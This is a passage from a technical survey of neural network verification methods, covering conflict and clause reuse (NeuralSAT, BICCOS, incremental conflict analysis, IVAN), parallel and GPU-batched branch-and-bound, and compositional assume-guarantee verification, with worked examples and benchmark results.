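Having to modify the verifier is another obstacle. The 2019 loop could switch to a faster verifier whenever one appeared, but AR4 is tied to Marabou's search, and its implementation is a proof of concept. The fastest current tools bound many subproblems at once on graphics processors. To use residual reasoning, they would have to check the guard conditions and the clauses for each subproblem, and no one has published measurements of that overhead. Elboher and colleagues also hope to combine residual reasoning with other abstraction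 methods, such as DeepAbstract. However, DeepAbstract's reduced networks do not over-approximate the original, so the inequality N''(x) ≤ N'(x), which the whole proof depends on, does not hold for them.

There appears to be no independent evaluation of AR4. The Hebrew University's publication records list 11 Scopus citations for the conference paper by Elboher and colleagues and 3 for the journal version. More recent work by the same group, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), reuses failed branches across queries on a single fixed network. It needs no guard conditions because no neuron changes between queries.

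## Reusing failed branches within one query and across related queries

Residual reasoning has to establish which failed branches would still fail after the network changes. If the network stays fixed, a verifier can record a failed branch and reuse the record wherever the same phases recur, later in the same search or in a related query. SAT solvers have recorded and reused failed branches in this way since the late 1990s.

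### Conflict-driven clause learning

The classic SAT-solving procedure, DPLL, guesses a value for one variable, applies unit propagation to find what follows from it, and guesses again. If a clause becomes false, it returns to the latest guess and tries the opposite value. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) also identifies which guesses caused each failure and adds a clause that excludes that combination.

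Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with four clauses:

- ¬r1 ∨ r2
- ¬r1 ∨ r3 ∨ r5
- ¬r2 ∨ r4
- ¬r3 ∨ ¬r4

Suppose the solver's third guess makes r5 false, its fourth and fifth set other variables, and its sixth makes r1 true. Unit propagation then makes r2, r4 and r3 true, so the last clause is false. The solver traces this back and finds that it set r4 because of r2, r2 because of r1, and r3 because r1 was true and r5 false. The failure comes from r1 being true while r5 is false, so the solver learns the clause ¬r1 ∨ r5.

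The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to the failure, so the solver undoes everything after the third guess, and the new clause immediately makes r1 false. Plain DPLL would only flip r1 and could then repeat the same failure for each other combination of values of the fourth and fifth variables.

### NeuralSAT

Many problems mix true-or-false choices with arithmetic. For these, a scheme called DPLL(T) pairs the SAT procedure with a "theory solver", which checks whether the current choices are consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT, the tool of Duong and colleagues, applies this scheme to networks, with one phase variable per neuron. Its initial clauses state only that each neuron is active or inactive. Everything useful therefore has to come from the theory solver, which does the following for each set of guessed phases:

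1. It solves a linear program with the input box, the forbidden output and the neurons whose phases are fixed, leaving out the other ReLUs. If the program has no solution, the branch fails.
2. It tightens the input box and computes linear bounds of the CROWN type. If the output cannot meet the forbidden condition, the branch fails.
3. Otherwise, it sets the phase of every neuron whose new range lies on one side of zero.

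Suppose NeuralSAT starts the query "can y exceed 2.5?" by guessing that neuron 1 is inactive. That branch fails, so the tool learns the one-term clause r1, which makes neuron 1 active for the rest of the search. It then visits the remaining nodes of the earlier branch-and-bound tree, so it computes the same five bounds before it returns UNSAT.

Learning saved no work because each learned clause only excluded a branch that the search had already finished. More generally, a conflict that contains every split on its path can't help in the same tree, because any other leaf differs from the failed branch in at least one of those splits and so already satisfies the clause. To save work, a conflict must either be shorter than its path or be reused in a search that splits neurons in a different order.

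NeuralSAT restarts with a different order of splits after 300 branches or 50 seconds, up to three times per query. Each restart discards all guesses but keeps the learned clauses.

Duong and colleagues tested the effect of restarts on 60 robustness queries for image networks, having removed those that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, solved within 20 seconds. With a 30-minute limit, NeuralSAT proved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without. Restarts reduced the median number of guesses by 9%, although each one repeats some work. On the ten fastest queries, restarts only added overhead.

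Duong and colleagues never switched off clause learning, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the clauses from the effect of trying another order. They argue that restarting without clauses would amount to rerunning the verifier with a new random seed and would help little, but they did not measure this. α,β-CROWN proved all 60 queries without learning clauses.

The clauses were also long, averaging 16 terms on the largest network, which had 62,464 neurons. Duong and colleagues calculate that such a clause can exclude 2^62,448 phase combinations, but that is only one in 65,536 of all combinations. Unit propagation can't use the clause until the search has fixed 15 of its 16 phases.

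The tool has since improved, and in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), its developers attribute a significant gain in performance to checks for stable neurons, a parallel beam search and new restart strategies. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *NeuralSAT* (2025) that the tool rose from fourth place in 2023 to second in 2024. Ladner and colleagues report that it placed fourth in 2026.

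### Failed branches as cutting planes

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that turns each conflict into a linear inequality. Unlike a clause, the inequality can tighten bounds before the search has split any of the neurons it involves. BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN.

Let p_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If a branch with active neurons A and inactive neurons I contains no counterexample, then every counterexample satisfies

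Σ_{i in A} p_i − Σ_{i in I} p_i ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. The three closed leaves of the running tree give the following conflicts.

| Failed branch | Clause | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | r1 | p1 ≥ 1 |
| both active | ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 | p1 + p2 ≤ 1 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | ¬r1 ∨ r2 | p1 ≤ p2 |

The relaxation lets each p_i take any value between 0 and 1 and includes the constraint a_i ≤ u_i·p_i. Both neurons have u = 2, so y ≤ 2·p1 + 2·p2. Adding the cut p1 + p2 ≤ 1 lowers the root bound on y from 3 to 2, which verifies the query without a split. Unlike the cuts described earlier, this one does not hold for every input. It excludes (1, 0), where both neurons are active, but y is only 2 there, so the cut removes no counterexample.

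The verifier finds this cut only after it has closed the branch with both neurons active. By then the only open leaf has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which already satisfies the cut. In a new tree, the same cut would end the search at the root. BICCOS therefore begins with several shallow trees that split different neurons and share their cuts. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often and continues with ordinary search.

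The cuts also had to work with bound propagation on a graphics processor. Once the search splits a neuron, its phase variable p_i becomes a constant, and the original GCP-CROWN formula did not handle this. Rewriting the cuts for every subproblem would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues changed the formula to account for the fixed phases, which lets all subproblems share one unmodified set of cuts.

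### Shortening a conflict

A cut with fewer neurons excludes more branches. If neuron 2 being inactive is enough to rule out a counterexample, the cut excludes every branch where neuron 2 is inactive, whether neuron 1 is active or not.

To shorten a conflict, BICCOS scores each split by how much it improved the bound. It keeps every neuron whose split multiplier (the β of β-CROWN) is positive and drops those with a zero multiplier whose scores fall in the lower half. It then recomputes the bound with only the remaining splits. If this bound still verifies the subproblem, BICCOS adds the shorter cut.

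The two leaves with neuron 1 active show why the recomputation is necessary. Both closed without help from the multipliers, and splitting neuron 1 had improved neither bound, so BICCOS would try to drop neuron 1 from each conflict. With only neuron 2 fixed as inactive, y = a1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 ≤ 2, so that conflict shrinks to "neuron 2 inactive". With only neuron 2 fixed as active, the bound is 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3, so both neurons must stay in that conflict.

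BICCOS also merges cuts. For example, from p1 + p2 ≤ 1 and p1 ≤ p2 it infers p1 = 0, because neuron 1 cannot be active whichever phase neuron 2 is in. It searches breadth-first because subproblems near the root have few fixed phases, so their cuts involve few variables.

The table shows the percentage of robustness queries each version proved. The automatic version decides for each network whether to use several trees and whether to add cuts from an integer-programming solver.

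| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS, one tree | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Most of the gain comes from shortened cuts in a single tree. Searching several trees at the start added little, and it made the result one percentage point worse on CIFAR-100. The integer-programming solver found no cuts for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have 14 to 32 million parameters, whereas BICCOS found well over 100 per query on average.

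Cuts often reduced the number of subproblems. On CNN-A-Adv, the average fell from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 18,600 with one tree and 9,900 with the automatic version. On CNN-A-Mix-4, it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600 with one tree. This may be because BICCOS also solved harder queries there, proving 55% of queries compared with 51% for β-CROWN. On TinyImageNet, the average barely changed.

Another way to get short conflicts is to look at why the branch failed. *PICID* (2025) derives its clauses from proofs that a branch is infeasible, so a clause can leave out any phase that its proof does not use.

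### From one query to the next

Engineers often run many similar queries on the same network, for example to find the largest perturbation that leaves a label unchanged. According to Elsaleh and colleagues, conflicts from a query q1 also hold for a query q2 if q2 is a refinement of q1. This means that both queries concern the same network, the input region of q2 lies inside that of q1, and q1 forbids every output that q2 forbids.

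Every conflict of q1 then holds for q2. Any counterexample x of q2 is also a counterexample of q1, because x lies in the region of q1 and its output is forbidden in q1 too. Its phases are the same in both queries, because they depend only on x and the network. Since no counterexample of q1 has the phases in the conflict, no counterexample of q2 has them either.

The query "can y exceed 2.7?" refines "can y exceed 2.5?" because every output above 2.7 is also above 2.5. It can therefore inherit all three conflicts in the table. The clause r1 makes neuron 1 active, and the other two clauses then require neuron 2 to be both inactive and active. The SAT solver finds this contradiction without any split.

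In this case the clauses are not needed, because the first answer already implies the second. They matter when the first search stopped early, for example if it ran out of time after closing the branch with neuron 1 inactive and the branch with both neurons active. The two recorded clauses then leave the new query only one phase combination to check, with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, which a single bound can close.

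None of the three conflicts may be assumed for "can y exceed 1.5?", which forbids more outputs. Each of them is in fact false for that query:

- At (1, 0), both neurons are active and y is 2.
- At (0.9, 0.95), only neuron 1 is active and y is 1.85.
- At (0.9, −0.95), only neuron 2 is active and y is 1.85.

A verifier that inherited all three would wrongly return UNSAT.

The refinement condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. All three leaves closed with a bound of 2, so the conflicts hold for every threshold of 2 or more. A verifier that stored the bound with each conflict could reuse the conflicts for "can y exceed 2.2?", even though that query does not refine the original. The published method does not include this extension.

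### The conflict analyser

Elsaleh and colleagues built the Incremental Conflict Analyser around the SAT solver CaDiCaL and added it to Marabou. It stores each conflict with the query that produced it. Each new query comes with a list of the earlier queries it refines, and the analyser loads their conflicts into a fresh SAT solver.

At each node, Marabou computes bounds as usual. If they don't decide the node, it passes the current phases to the SAT solver as assumptions. If the solver finds that the phases contradict the clauses, Marabou closes the node. Otherwise the solver returns any phases that follow from the clauses, and Marabou adds them as constraints. When the bounds close a node, the analyser records its phases as a new conflict, unless it already holds a conflict made up of a subset of those phases.

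The researchers tested this on three tasks.

For each of 1,000 MNIST images, the verifier searched for the robustness radius, the largest safe perturbation, to within 0.001 by testing one radius after another. Each query reused conflicts from earlier queries with a larger radius. Once a radius is proved safe, smaller ones need no testing, so those earlier queries had all ended in a counterexample or a timeout, and all the reused conflicts came from unfinished searches.

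**Input splitting.** These queries came from training a certificate that a spacecraft's docking controller is safe. If a query timed out, the verifier halved the input box and passed the query's conflicts to both halves. The first attempt had a 5-second limit, and each further split raised the limit by half.

To explain the classification of traffic sign images, the verifier looked for a small set of pixels that determines the predicted class however the other pixels change. After a SAT answer or a timeout, it held more pixels fixed, which shrank the input region and made the next query a refinement of the previous one. After an UNSAT answer, it tested other pixels, so neither query refined the other.

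The table gives averages per task. An effect is a node closed or a phase set by inherited conflicts.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 160 solved, 315.6 s | 185 solved, 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting (491 queries) | 489 solved, 84.1 s | 491 solved, 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations (70 images) | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

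The speedup was 1.35 times for the radius and 1.92 times for input splitting. It is surprising that fewer than two effects per task could nearly halve the running time. Closing a node near the root can remove a large subtree, which may explain part of the speedup. The new version of Marabou also keeps the encoded network loaded between queries. If the baseline encodes the network again for each query, some of the speedup does not come from conflicts.

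### Reusing the tree after the network changes

Engineers also change networks slightly after verifying them, for example by rounding the weights to save memory. The proof that conflicts can be reused then no longer applies, because the changed network can give the same input different phases and a different output. IVAN, a 2023 tool by Ugare and colleagues, handles such changes by reusing the search tree. According to Elsaleh and colleagues, it resumes the search from the leaves of the earlier tree and reuses the splits that worked well.

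Suppose the output of the example network changes to 1.1·a1 + a2. The three old leaves still cover all phase combinations, because coverage depends only on which neurons the tree splits. A verifier can start from these leaves and recompute their bounds, which are now 2, 2.2 and 2.2. All three leaves close, so the verifier computes three bounds instead of the five or more that a new search would need.

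With 1.3·a1 + a2, at least one of the same leaves no longer closes, and the input (1, 1) is a real counterexample, giving 2.6. A verifier that reused the old conflicts would miss it and return UNSAT.

The verifier no longer checks an inherited conflict, so it needs a proof that the conflict still holds. An inherited tree is only a suggestion about where to split. The verifier recomputes the bound at every leaf, so a bad tree can waste time but can't cause a wrong answer, and IVAN therefore needs no refinement relation. Because IVAN still has to bound every leaf, skipping the inner nodes at most halves the work, as with BMiner, and any larger saving has to come from better splits.

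### When the records cost more than they save

The analyser calls a SAT solver at every node that the bounds leave open, and it compares every new conflict with the stored ones. Cuts take more computation, because each adds a multiplier that the verifier must optimise in every subproblem. BICCOS limits this by shortening conflicts only during the first 40 rounds of the search and trying only once for each.

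Long conflicts are less useful because they apply less often. Elsaleh and colleagues record every split on the path, including those that the failure did not need, and leave shortening the conflicts to future work. In the explanation task, the verifier recorded about 40 conflicts for each time one had an effect, compared with about 13 in the radius task. Each attempt to shorten a conflict would take another bound computation, which the verifier could otherwise use on an open subproblem.

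If the bounds close most branches early, there is little to learn. Of the 1,000 traffic-sign images, 930 produced no conflicts that a later query could have used. Of the 680 spacecraft queries, Marabou solved 189 on the first attempt. Elsaleh and colleagues left both groups out of their averages, so the table covers only cases where reuse was possible. Even among the 70 remaining images, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead for the first 20 seconds, while the version with reuse was still building up its records.

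## Running verification in parallel

Reusing failed branches reduces the number of subproblems a verifier has to bound, while running subproblems in parallel gets through the same number in less time. Branch-and-bound suits parallel hardware because its open subproblems are independent. The verifier can close them in any order, returning UNSAT once all are closed, and can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. The speed-up is the running time on one processor divided by the running time on several. Eight processors could ideally give a speed-up of 8, but uneven subproblems, discarded work and memory limits usually keep it lower.

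### Split-and-Conquer

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe how Marabou divides a query among processor cores. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, works as follows:

1. Cut the query into as many pieces as there are cores and put them in a queue, each with a time limit.
2. Let every idle core take a piece from the queue and run the ordinary verifier on it.
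3. If a piece is SAT, return SAT. If it is UNSAT, discard it.
4. If a piece reaches its time limit, cut it into four and add these to the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.
5. If the queue is empty and no core is still working, return UNSAT.

The first time limit, in seconds, is a tenth of the network's size, which is about 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network. Each core only receives a piece of the problem and sends back an answer, so the cores exchange very little data.

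Step 4 balances the load. Nobody knows in advance which pieces are hard, so with a fixed division, seven cores might finish in ten seconds and then sit idle for an hour while the eighth continues. Splitting the hard piece again gives the idle cores work, but the verifier discards its progress on every piece that times out.

Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than a quarter of the calls to the verifier can time out on an UNSAT query, because each timeout creates four new calls. With eight initial pieces and ten timeouts, there are 48 calls, of which 21% time out. However, timeouts can take up more than a quarter of the running time. If a piece times out after 30 seconds and each of its four parts is then solved in 10, the timeout accounts for 30 of the 70 seconds.

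### Where to cut

A good cut produces pieces that are easier than the original problem and about as hard as each other. Suppose one cut gives pieces that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives pieces that take 150 and 160. Both cuts create 310 seconds of work, but two cores finish after 300 seconds with the first cut and after 160 with the second.

To split a query, Marabou can halve the range of an input or fix the phase of a neuron. Wu and colleagues choose the neuron by its polarity, (l + u)/(u − l), which lies between −1 and 1 for an unstable neuron. A neuron with range [−4, 4] has polarity 0, and one with range [−2, 18] has polarity 0.8. Fixing the second neuron as active removes only a small part of its range, so the resulting subquery is likely to be nearly as hard as the original. The method therefore picks the neuron with polarity closest to 0. It considers only the first 5%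 of the unstable neurons, counted from the input, because more of the network depends on early neurons.

The experiment compared one core with eight on 680 queries, each with a one-hour limit. TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The MNIST networks have 10 or 20 layers of at most 20 neurons. Neurify is another verifier that runs in parallel.

| Queries solved | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) |
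|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one core | 141 | 175 | 151 |
| Eight cores, input splitting | 175 | 144 | 97 |
| Eight cores, phase splitting | 170 | 181 | 203 |
| Eight cores, all techniques | 176 | 184 | 214 |
| Neurify, eight cores | 172 | 181 | 180 |

On MNIST, eight cores with input splitting solved 54 fewer queries than one core. Halving the range of one of the 784 pixels fixes the phases of very few neurons, so each subquery is about as hard as the original and the cores repeat each other's work. Marabou 2.0 splits inputs by default only when there are at most ten, according to Wu and colleagues' 2024 description of the tool.

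Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on a network whose hidden neurons mostly output only −1 or 1. With eight cores and a 5,000-second limit, Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries when it used polarity to choose splits, compared with 218 when it used input splitting.

Every configuration solved all the queries for two ACAS Xu rules, so the speed-up can be measured directly on those rules. The table gives the total time for each rule's 42 UNSAT queries, with the speed-up over one core in brackets.

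| | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one core | 18,254 s | 6,689 s |
| Eight cores, input splitting | 4,900 s (3.7) | 1,468 s (4.6) |
| Eight cores, phase splitting | 4,569 s (4.0) | 2,205 s (3.0) |
| Eight cores, input splitting and preprocessing | 6,571 s (2.8) | 3,404 s (2.0) |
| Neurify, eight cores | 742 s | 49 s |

Eight cores gave about half the ideal eightfold speed-up. Some of the gain may come from settings that Wu and colleagues tuned for the parallel runs. Neurify took only 49 seconds on rule 4, so using a better-suited algorithm saved far more time than adding seven cores.

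### Preprocessing and the order of phases

The preprocessing pass in the table, called iterative propagation, looks for neurons that would be bad to split on. For each unstable neuron, a core sets the neuron to the phase that covers the smaller part of its range and gives the verifier two seconds to prove this case UNSAT. If the proof succeeds, any counterexample must have the neuron in the other phase, so the verifier fixes it there. The pass repeats until it fixes no more neurons.

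In the running example, which asks whether y can exceed 2.5, one core could assume that neuron 1 is inactive while another assumes that neuron 2 is inactive. Either assumption limits y to at most 2, so both neurons must be active for y to exceed 2.5. But then y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2, so the query is UNSAT, and no search tree is needed.

The tests are independent, so they parallelise well, but there are many of them. For 300 unstable neurons, one pass can take 600 seconds of processor time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. This explains why preprocessing more than doubled the total time for rule 4. Over the whole benchmark set, preprocessing raised the number of solved queries from 566 to 574, but the version with preprocessing had solved fewer queries for the first 500 seconds. With 32 cores, longer tests fixed more neurons, but preprocessing stopped saving time overall once the limit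 exceeded eight seconds per neuron.

Polarity also determines which phase a core explores first after a split. Marabou starts with the phase that covers more of the neuron's range, where a counterexample is more likely. This raised the number of solved SAT queries from 101 to 105 and, less expectedly, the number of solved UNSAT queries from 458 to 461. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rule also improves the order in which Marabou splits neurons, because Marabou applies the same rule when repairing violated ReLU constraints.

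### A thousand workers

To test Split-and-Conquer with more processors, Wu and colleagues ran it on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that runs many short programs at once. They ran five of the hardest UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu with between 4 and 1,000 workers. With the same number of workers, the method was about as fast on Lambda as on a single machine, so sending pieces of a query over the network added little overhead.

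Each doubling of the workers cut the running time by about the same factor until there were more than a hundred workers and the total time was down to a few minutes. After that, the gains shrank. One reason may be that successive timeouts on the same part of the input box cannot overlap. The cloud runs started with a time limit of 5 seconds, which grew by half with each round of cutting, so a part that needs six rounds spends about 104 seconds on timeouts regardless of the number of workers. The experiment used only input splitting, and scaling phase splitting to hundreds of workers remained future work.

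### Portfolios

Marabou 2.0 also has a portfolio mode. Every worker solves the whole query with a different random seed, and the first to finish determines the answer. The seeds matter because Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, makes random moves as it tries to reduce the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints.

A portfolio needs no cutting rule and no communication, but it helps only if the running time varies a lot between seeds. Suppose a run takes 10 seconds half of the time and 1,000 seconds otherwise, an average of 505 seconds. With eight workers, the chance that all eight runs are slow is 1 in 256, and the average falls to about 14 seconds, a speed-up of 36. If every run takes 500 seconds, there is no speed-up. Large variation is most likely for SAT queries, where a lucky seed can lead straight to a counterexample, while an UNSAT proof has to cover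 the whole input region whatever the seed.

Different verifiers can also form a portfolio. In the 2020 experiments, taking the better result of Marabou and Neurify for each query would have solved significantly more queries than any combination of Marabou's own settings. Neurify solved many queries very quickly but few after 1,500 seconds, while Marabou continued to solve queries after that.

### Batches on a graphics processor

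Back-substitution consists of matrix multiplications. The subproblems of a query all use the same weights and differ only in their neuron ranges, fixed phases, slopes α and split multipliers β. A verifier can therefore stack the coefficient matrices of thousands of subproblems in one array and bound all the subproblems with one sequence of operations. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast at this because they apply the same instruction to many numbers at once.

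Linear programs don't fit this pattern well. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, and each program needs its own sequence of moves. Verifiers therefore usually solve linear programs on ordinary cores, one program per core.

For this reason, *Fast and Complete* replaced the usual linear program at each subproblem with batched back-substitution and gradient steps on the slopes, and kept linear programs only for the few cases where completeness requires them. It reported about a tenfold speed-up over verifiers based on linear programs. β-CROWN later removed most of the remaining need for a solver.

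Batching widens the speed advantage of quickly computed bounds over linear programs. Suppose 64 cores each solve a linear program in 0.1 seconds, and a GPU bounds a batch of 4,096 subproblems in the same time. The GPU then handles 64 times as many subproblems. The linear programs finish sooner only if their tighter bounds make the search tree more than 64 times smaller, which means removing more than six levels from a full binary tree.

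Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN, bounds up to hundreds of thousands of open subproblems in one batch.

### Memory and empty slots

Batch size depends mainly on memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured α,β-CROWN on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons. Peak memory was 212 megabytes for a batch of 512 subproblems and 1,537 megabytes for 4,096, so each additional subproblem took about 0.37 megabytes. The weights take only 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all the rest is used for the α slopes, because the verifier keeps a separate slope for each combination of subproblem, neuron and bound it computes.

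Ladner and colleagues list ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition as running on a machine whose GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory. About 65,000 of these MNIST subproblems would fit in that memory. A medium-sized residual network (one with connections that skip layers) for CIFAR-100 needed 960 megabytes for a batch of 64 subproblems. If memory use grows in proportion to batch size, only about 1,600 of them would fit. Agate, which uses plain intervals, also needed smaller batches on benchmarks with large models.

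A large batch is useful only if the verifier has enough subproblems to fill it. If the search starts with one subproblem and each round splits every open one in two, it takes 12 rounds to produce enough for a batch of 4,096. In those rounds, the verifier bounds 4,095 subproblems in 49,152 slots, leaving more than 90% of the slots empty. The small median trees in the branching experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that many queries end before the batch fills.

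A verifier can fill the GPU's slots sooner by splitting several neurons at once. For the running query, the tree from the section on branch-and-bound needs five bounds in three rounds, because each round depends on the one before. Splitting both neurons at the start gives four subproblems, which the GPU bounds in a single round. In a larger tree, this can waste computation on subproblems whose common parent would have closed with one bound, but the extra bounds take almost no more time if the slots would otherwise be empty.

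Subproblems in the same batch also finish at different times. One may close after two gradient steps while another needs all of them. α,β-CROWN normally drops closed subproblems from the batch between steps and enlarges the batch when memory allows.

These features make parallel methods hard to compare. In early runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that their two-GPU version had a 27-fold advantage over one GPU. They traced this to different batch settings, which gave the two versions different workloads. The advantage disappeared when the settings were identical.

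### Running cheap stages first

Most verifiers run several methods from fastest to slowest and stop at the first one that decides the query. SuperSimple is a minimal example that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. α,β-CROWN continues with branch-and-bound if α-CROWN fails. For small networks, it can also pass the α-CROWN bounds to a mixed-integer programming solver.

An early stage saves time on average if the share of queries it decides is larger than its running time divided by that of the later stages. Suppose the complete search takes 100 seconds and a quick bound takes 1 second. If the quick bound decides 60% of the queries, the average time falls from 100 to 41 seconds. If it decides only 1%, the average stays at 100 seconds. On rule 4, Marabou's preprocessing took longer than the search time it saved.

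NNV's cascade, described earlier, runs sampling first, then two approximate star-set analyses, then an exact one. Its developers vary this order between benchmarks, so the first analysis may be either of the approximate methods or the exact one, depending on the size of the network and the input. The exact analysis runs well on several cores because each split produces stars that separate cores can process without exchanging data.

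Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University develops the verifier nnenum. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how it switches during the search between fast, coarse zonotopes and slower, more accurate star sets, depending on how complex the current subproblem is. This works because splitting makes the fast methods more precise. On the whole input square, the zonotope bound on y is 3, which is too loose to decide whether y exceeds 2.5. Once the search has fixed neuron 1 as inactive, the bound is 2, which rules out y > 2.5 on that branch.

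Stages can also run in parallel. Agate does this with its attack and its interval-based search, running both on the GPU except for very small models. The attack can then settle a SAT query before the search has computed a bound, and the search can settle an UNSAT query without waiting for the attack to finish, but the two compete for the same processor.

Another option is to measure a few subproblems before choosing a plan. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies robustness against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, far too many to check one by one. A subproblem can cover many sets at once, but its bound is then looser and more likely to fail. FocusBranch samples subproblems of several sizes, estimates how often the bound succeeds at each size and how long it takes, and starts the search with the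 plan that has the shortest predicted time.

For five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method. FocusBranch also splits and bounds subproblems in new ways, so this comparison does not show how much the planning contributes.

### Spreading one network over several GPUs

Batching requires the network and at least one set of relaxation coefficients to fit on the GPU. For networks that don't fit, Vorobyov and Ilyushin developed two techniques for spreading the data across GPUs and tested them on two GPUs.

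Tensor parallelism gives each GPU half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. Computing exact ranges for hidden neurons inside a divided block would require constant communication between GPUs, so the method uses plain intervals there. The bounds stay sound but become looser with depth. They matched the single-GPU bounds up to rounding for two-layer networks, but differed by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six, which makes the six-layer bounds useless.

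Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Just before a layer's computation, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the full weight matrix, which they discard afterwards. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical, but there is no gain in speed because both GPUs also have to communicate. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

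During branch-and-bound, FSDP saved little or nothing, because the α slopes fill the memory and FSDP divides only the weights. On the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network, the peak fell from 960 to 930 megabytes per GPU. On the MNIST network with a batch of 4,096, the peak was 1,541 megabytes per GPU, 4 more than on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin see dividing the slopes as the most important next step.

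Placing the first layers on one GPU and the later layers on another was ruled out because back-substitution passes through all layers for every bound, so the GPUs would have to send full weight matrices back and forth. Each GPU can also be given its own part of the search tree. This can speed up the search, but every GPU then needs a complete copy of the network.

### Cutting the network by depth

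Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, reduce memory use by analysing the network in parts. Their framework, CoVeNN, is part of the NeuralSAT project. It turns a query into a sequence of smaller ones, which an existing verifier solves.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is an established way to prove facts about large programs piece by piece. For a network cut into two parts, it needs an assumption, which is a condition on the values that pass from the first part to the second. The verifier proves two statements:

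- For every input in the region, the first part produces values that meet the assumption.
- For all values that meet the assumption, the output of the second part is at most c.

Together they imply that the query is UNSAT. The verifier needs to hold only one part's relaxation in memory at a time.

The difficulty is finding a good assumption. In the running example, suppose the network is cut just before the ReLUs, so z1 and z2 pass from the first part to the second. The simplest assumption is that each lies between −2 and 2. The second part could then receive z1 = z2 = 2 and output 4, so the proof that y is at most 2.5 fails. Adding the condition z1 + z2 ≤ 2 excludes this point. The condition is easy to prove for the first part, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. In the second part, y is either z1 + z2, one of them alone, or 0, so it is at most 2 and the proof succeeds.

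CoVeNN automates this step by repeatedly refining its assumptions until the smaller queries are accurate enough. The loop resembles CEGAR, except that it tightens a condition between two layers instead of restoring merged neurons.

Refinement can fail if the assumptions are convex, as they are when the verifier uses only linear inequalities. In the earlier example, a layer computes the smaller of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which is always 0. Any convex assumption that covers every pair of values the two ReLUs can produce also allows (0.5, 0.5). A verifier that cuts the network just before that layer therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.4, however often it refines the assumption. The verifier has to split the input at x = 0 or move the cut.

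Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 7 networks with 140 properties and report that it verified nearly 7 times as many properties as state-of-the-art verifiers. According to their slides, they developed the method because network sizes grow faster than GPU memory. This ratio is plausible on networks where other tools run out of memory, but it is weak evidence about smaller networks, where cutting the network can only lose information.

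Cutting by depth can also provide some parallelism. Once the verifier has chosen an assumption, the two proofs are independent, so two GPUs could run them at the same time. If the second proof fails, the verifier has to choose a stronger assumption and redo both proofs.

### Independent workers and shared conflicts

In Split-and-Conquer, two cores may both spend time ruling out the same combination of phases because they don't share the conflicts they find. Sharing every conflict would avoid this duplication, but the cores would have to communicate, and each would have to check a longer list of conflicts at every node.

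Whether other cores can use a conflict depends on how the problem was split. Suppose a core works on the piece in which neuron 1 is active and finds that neuron 2 can't be inactive there. Other cores can use this result if the clause also includes neuron 1, as in ¬r1 ∨ r2. If the core instead works on one half of the input box, its conflicts hold only for inputs in that half, and a clause about neuron phases can't express this restriction.

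Passing a piece's conflicts down to the smaller pieces cut from it is always safe, because each smaller piece is a refinement of the larger one in the sense of Elsaleh and colleagues. When Split-and-Conquer cuts a piece that has timed out, the four new pieces could inherit its conflicts, which would recover part of the discarded work without any communication between running cores. In the spacecraft experiment in the last section, input boxes inherited conflicts in this way.

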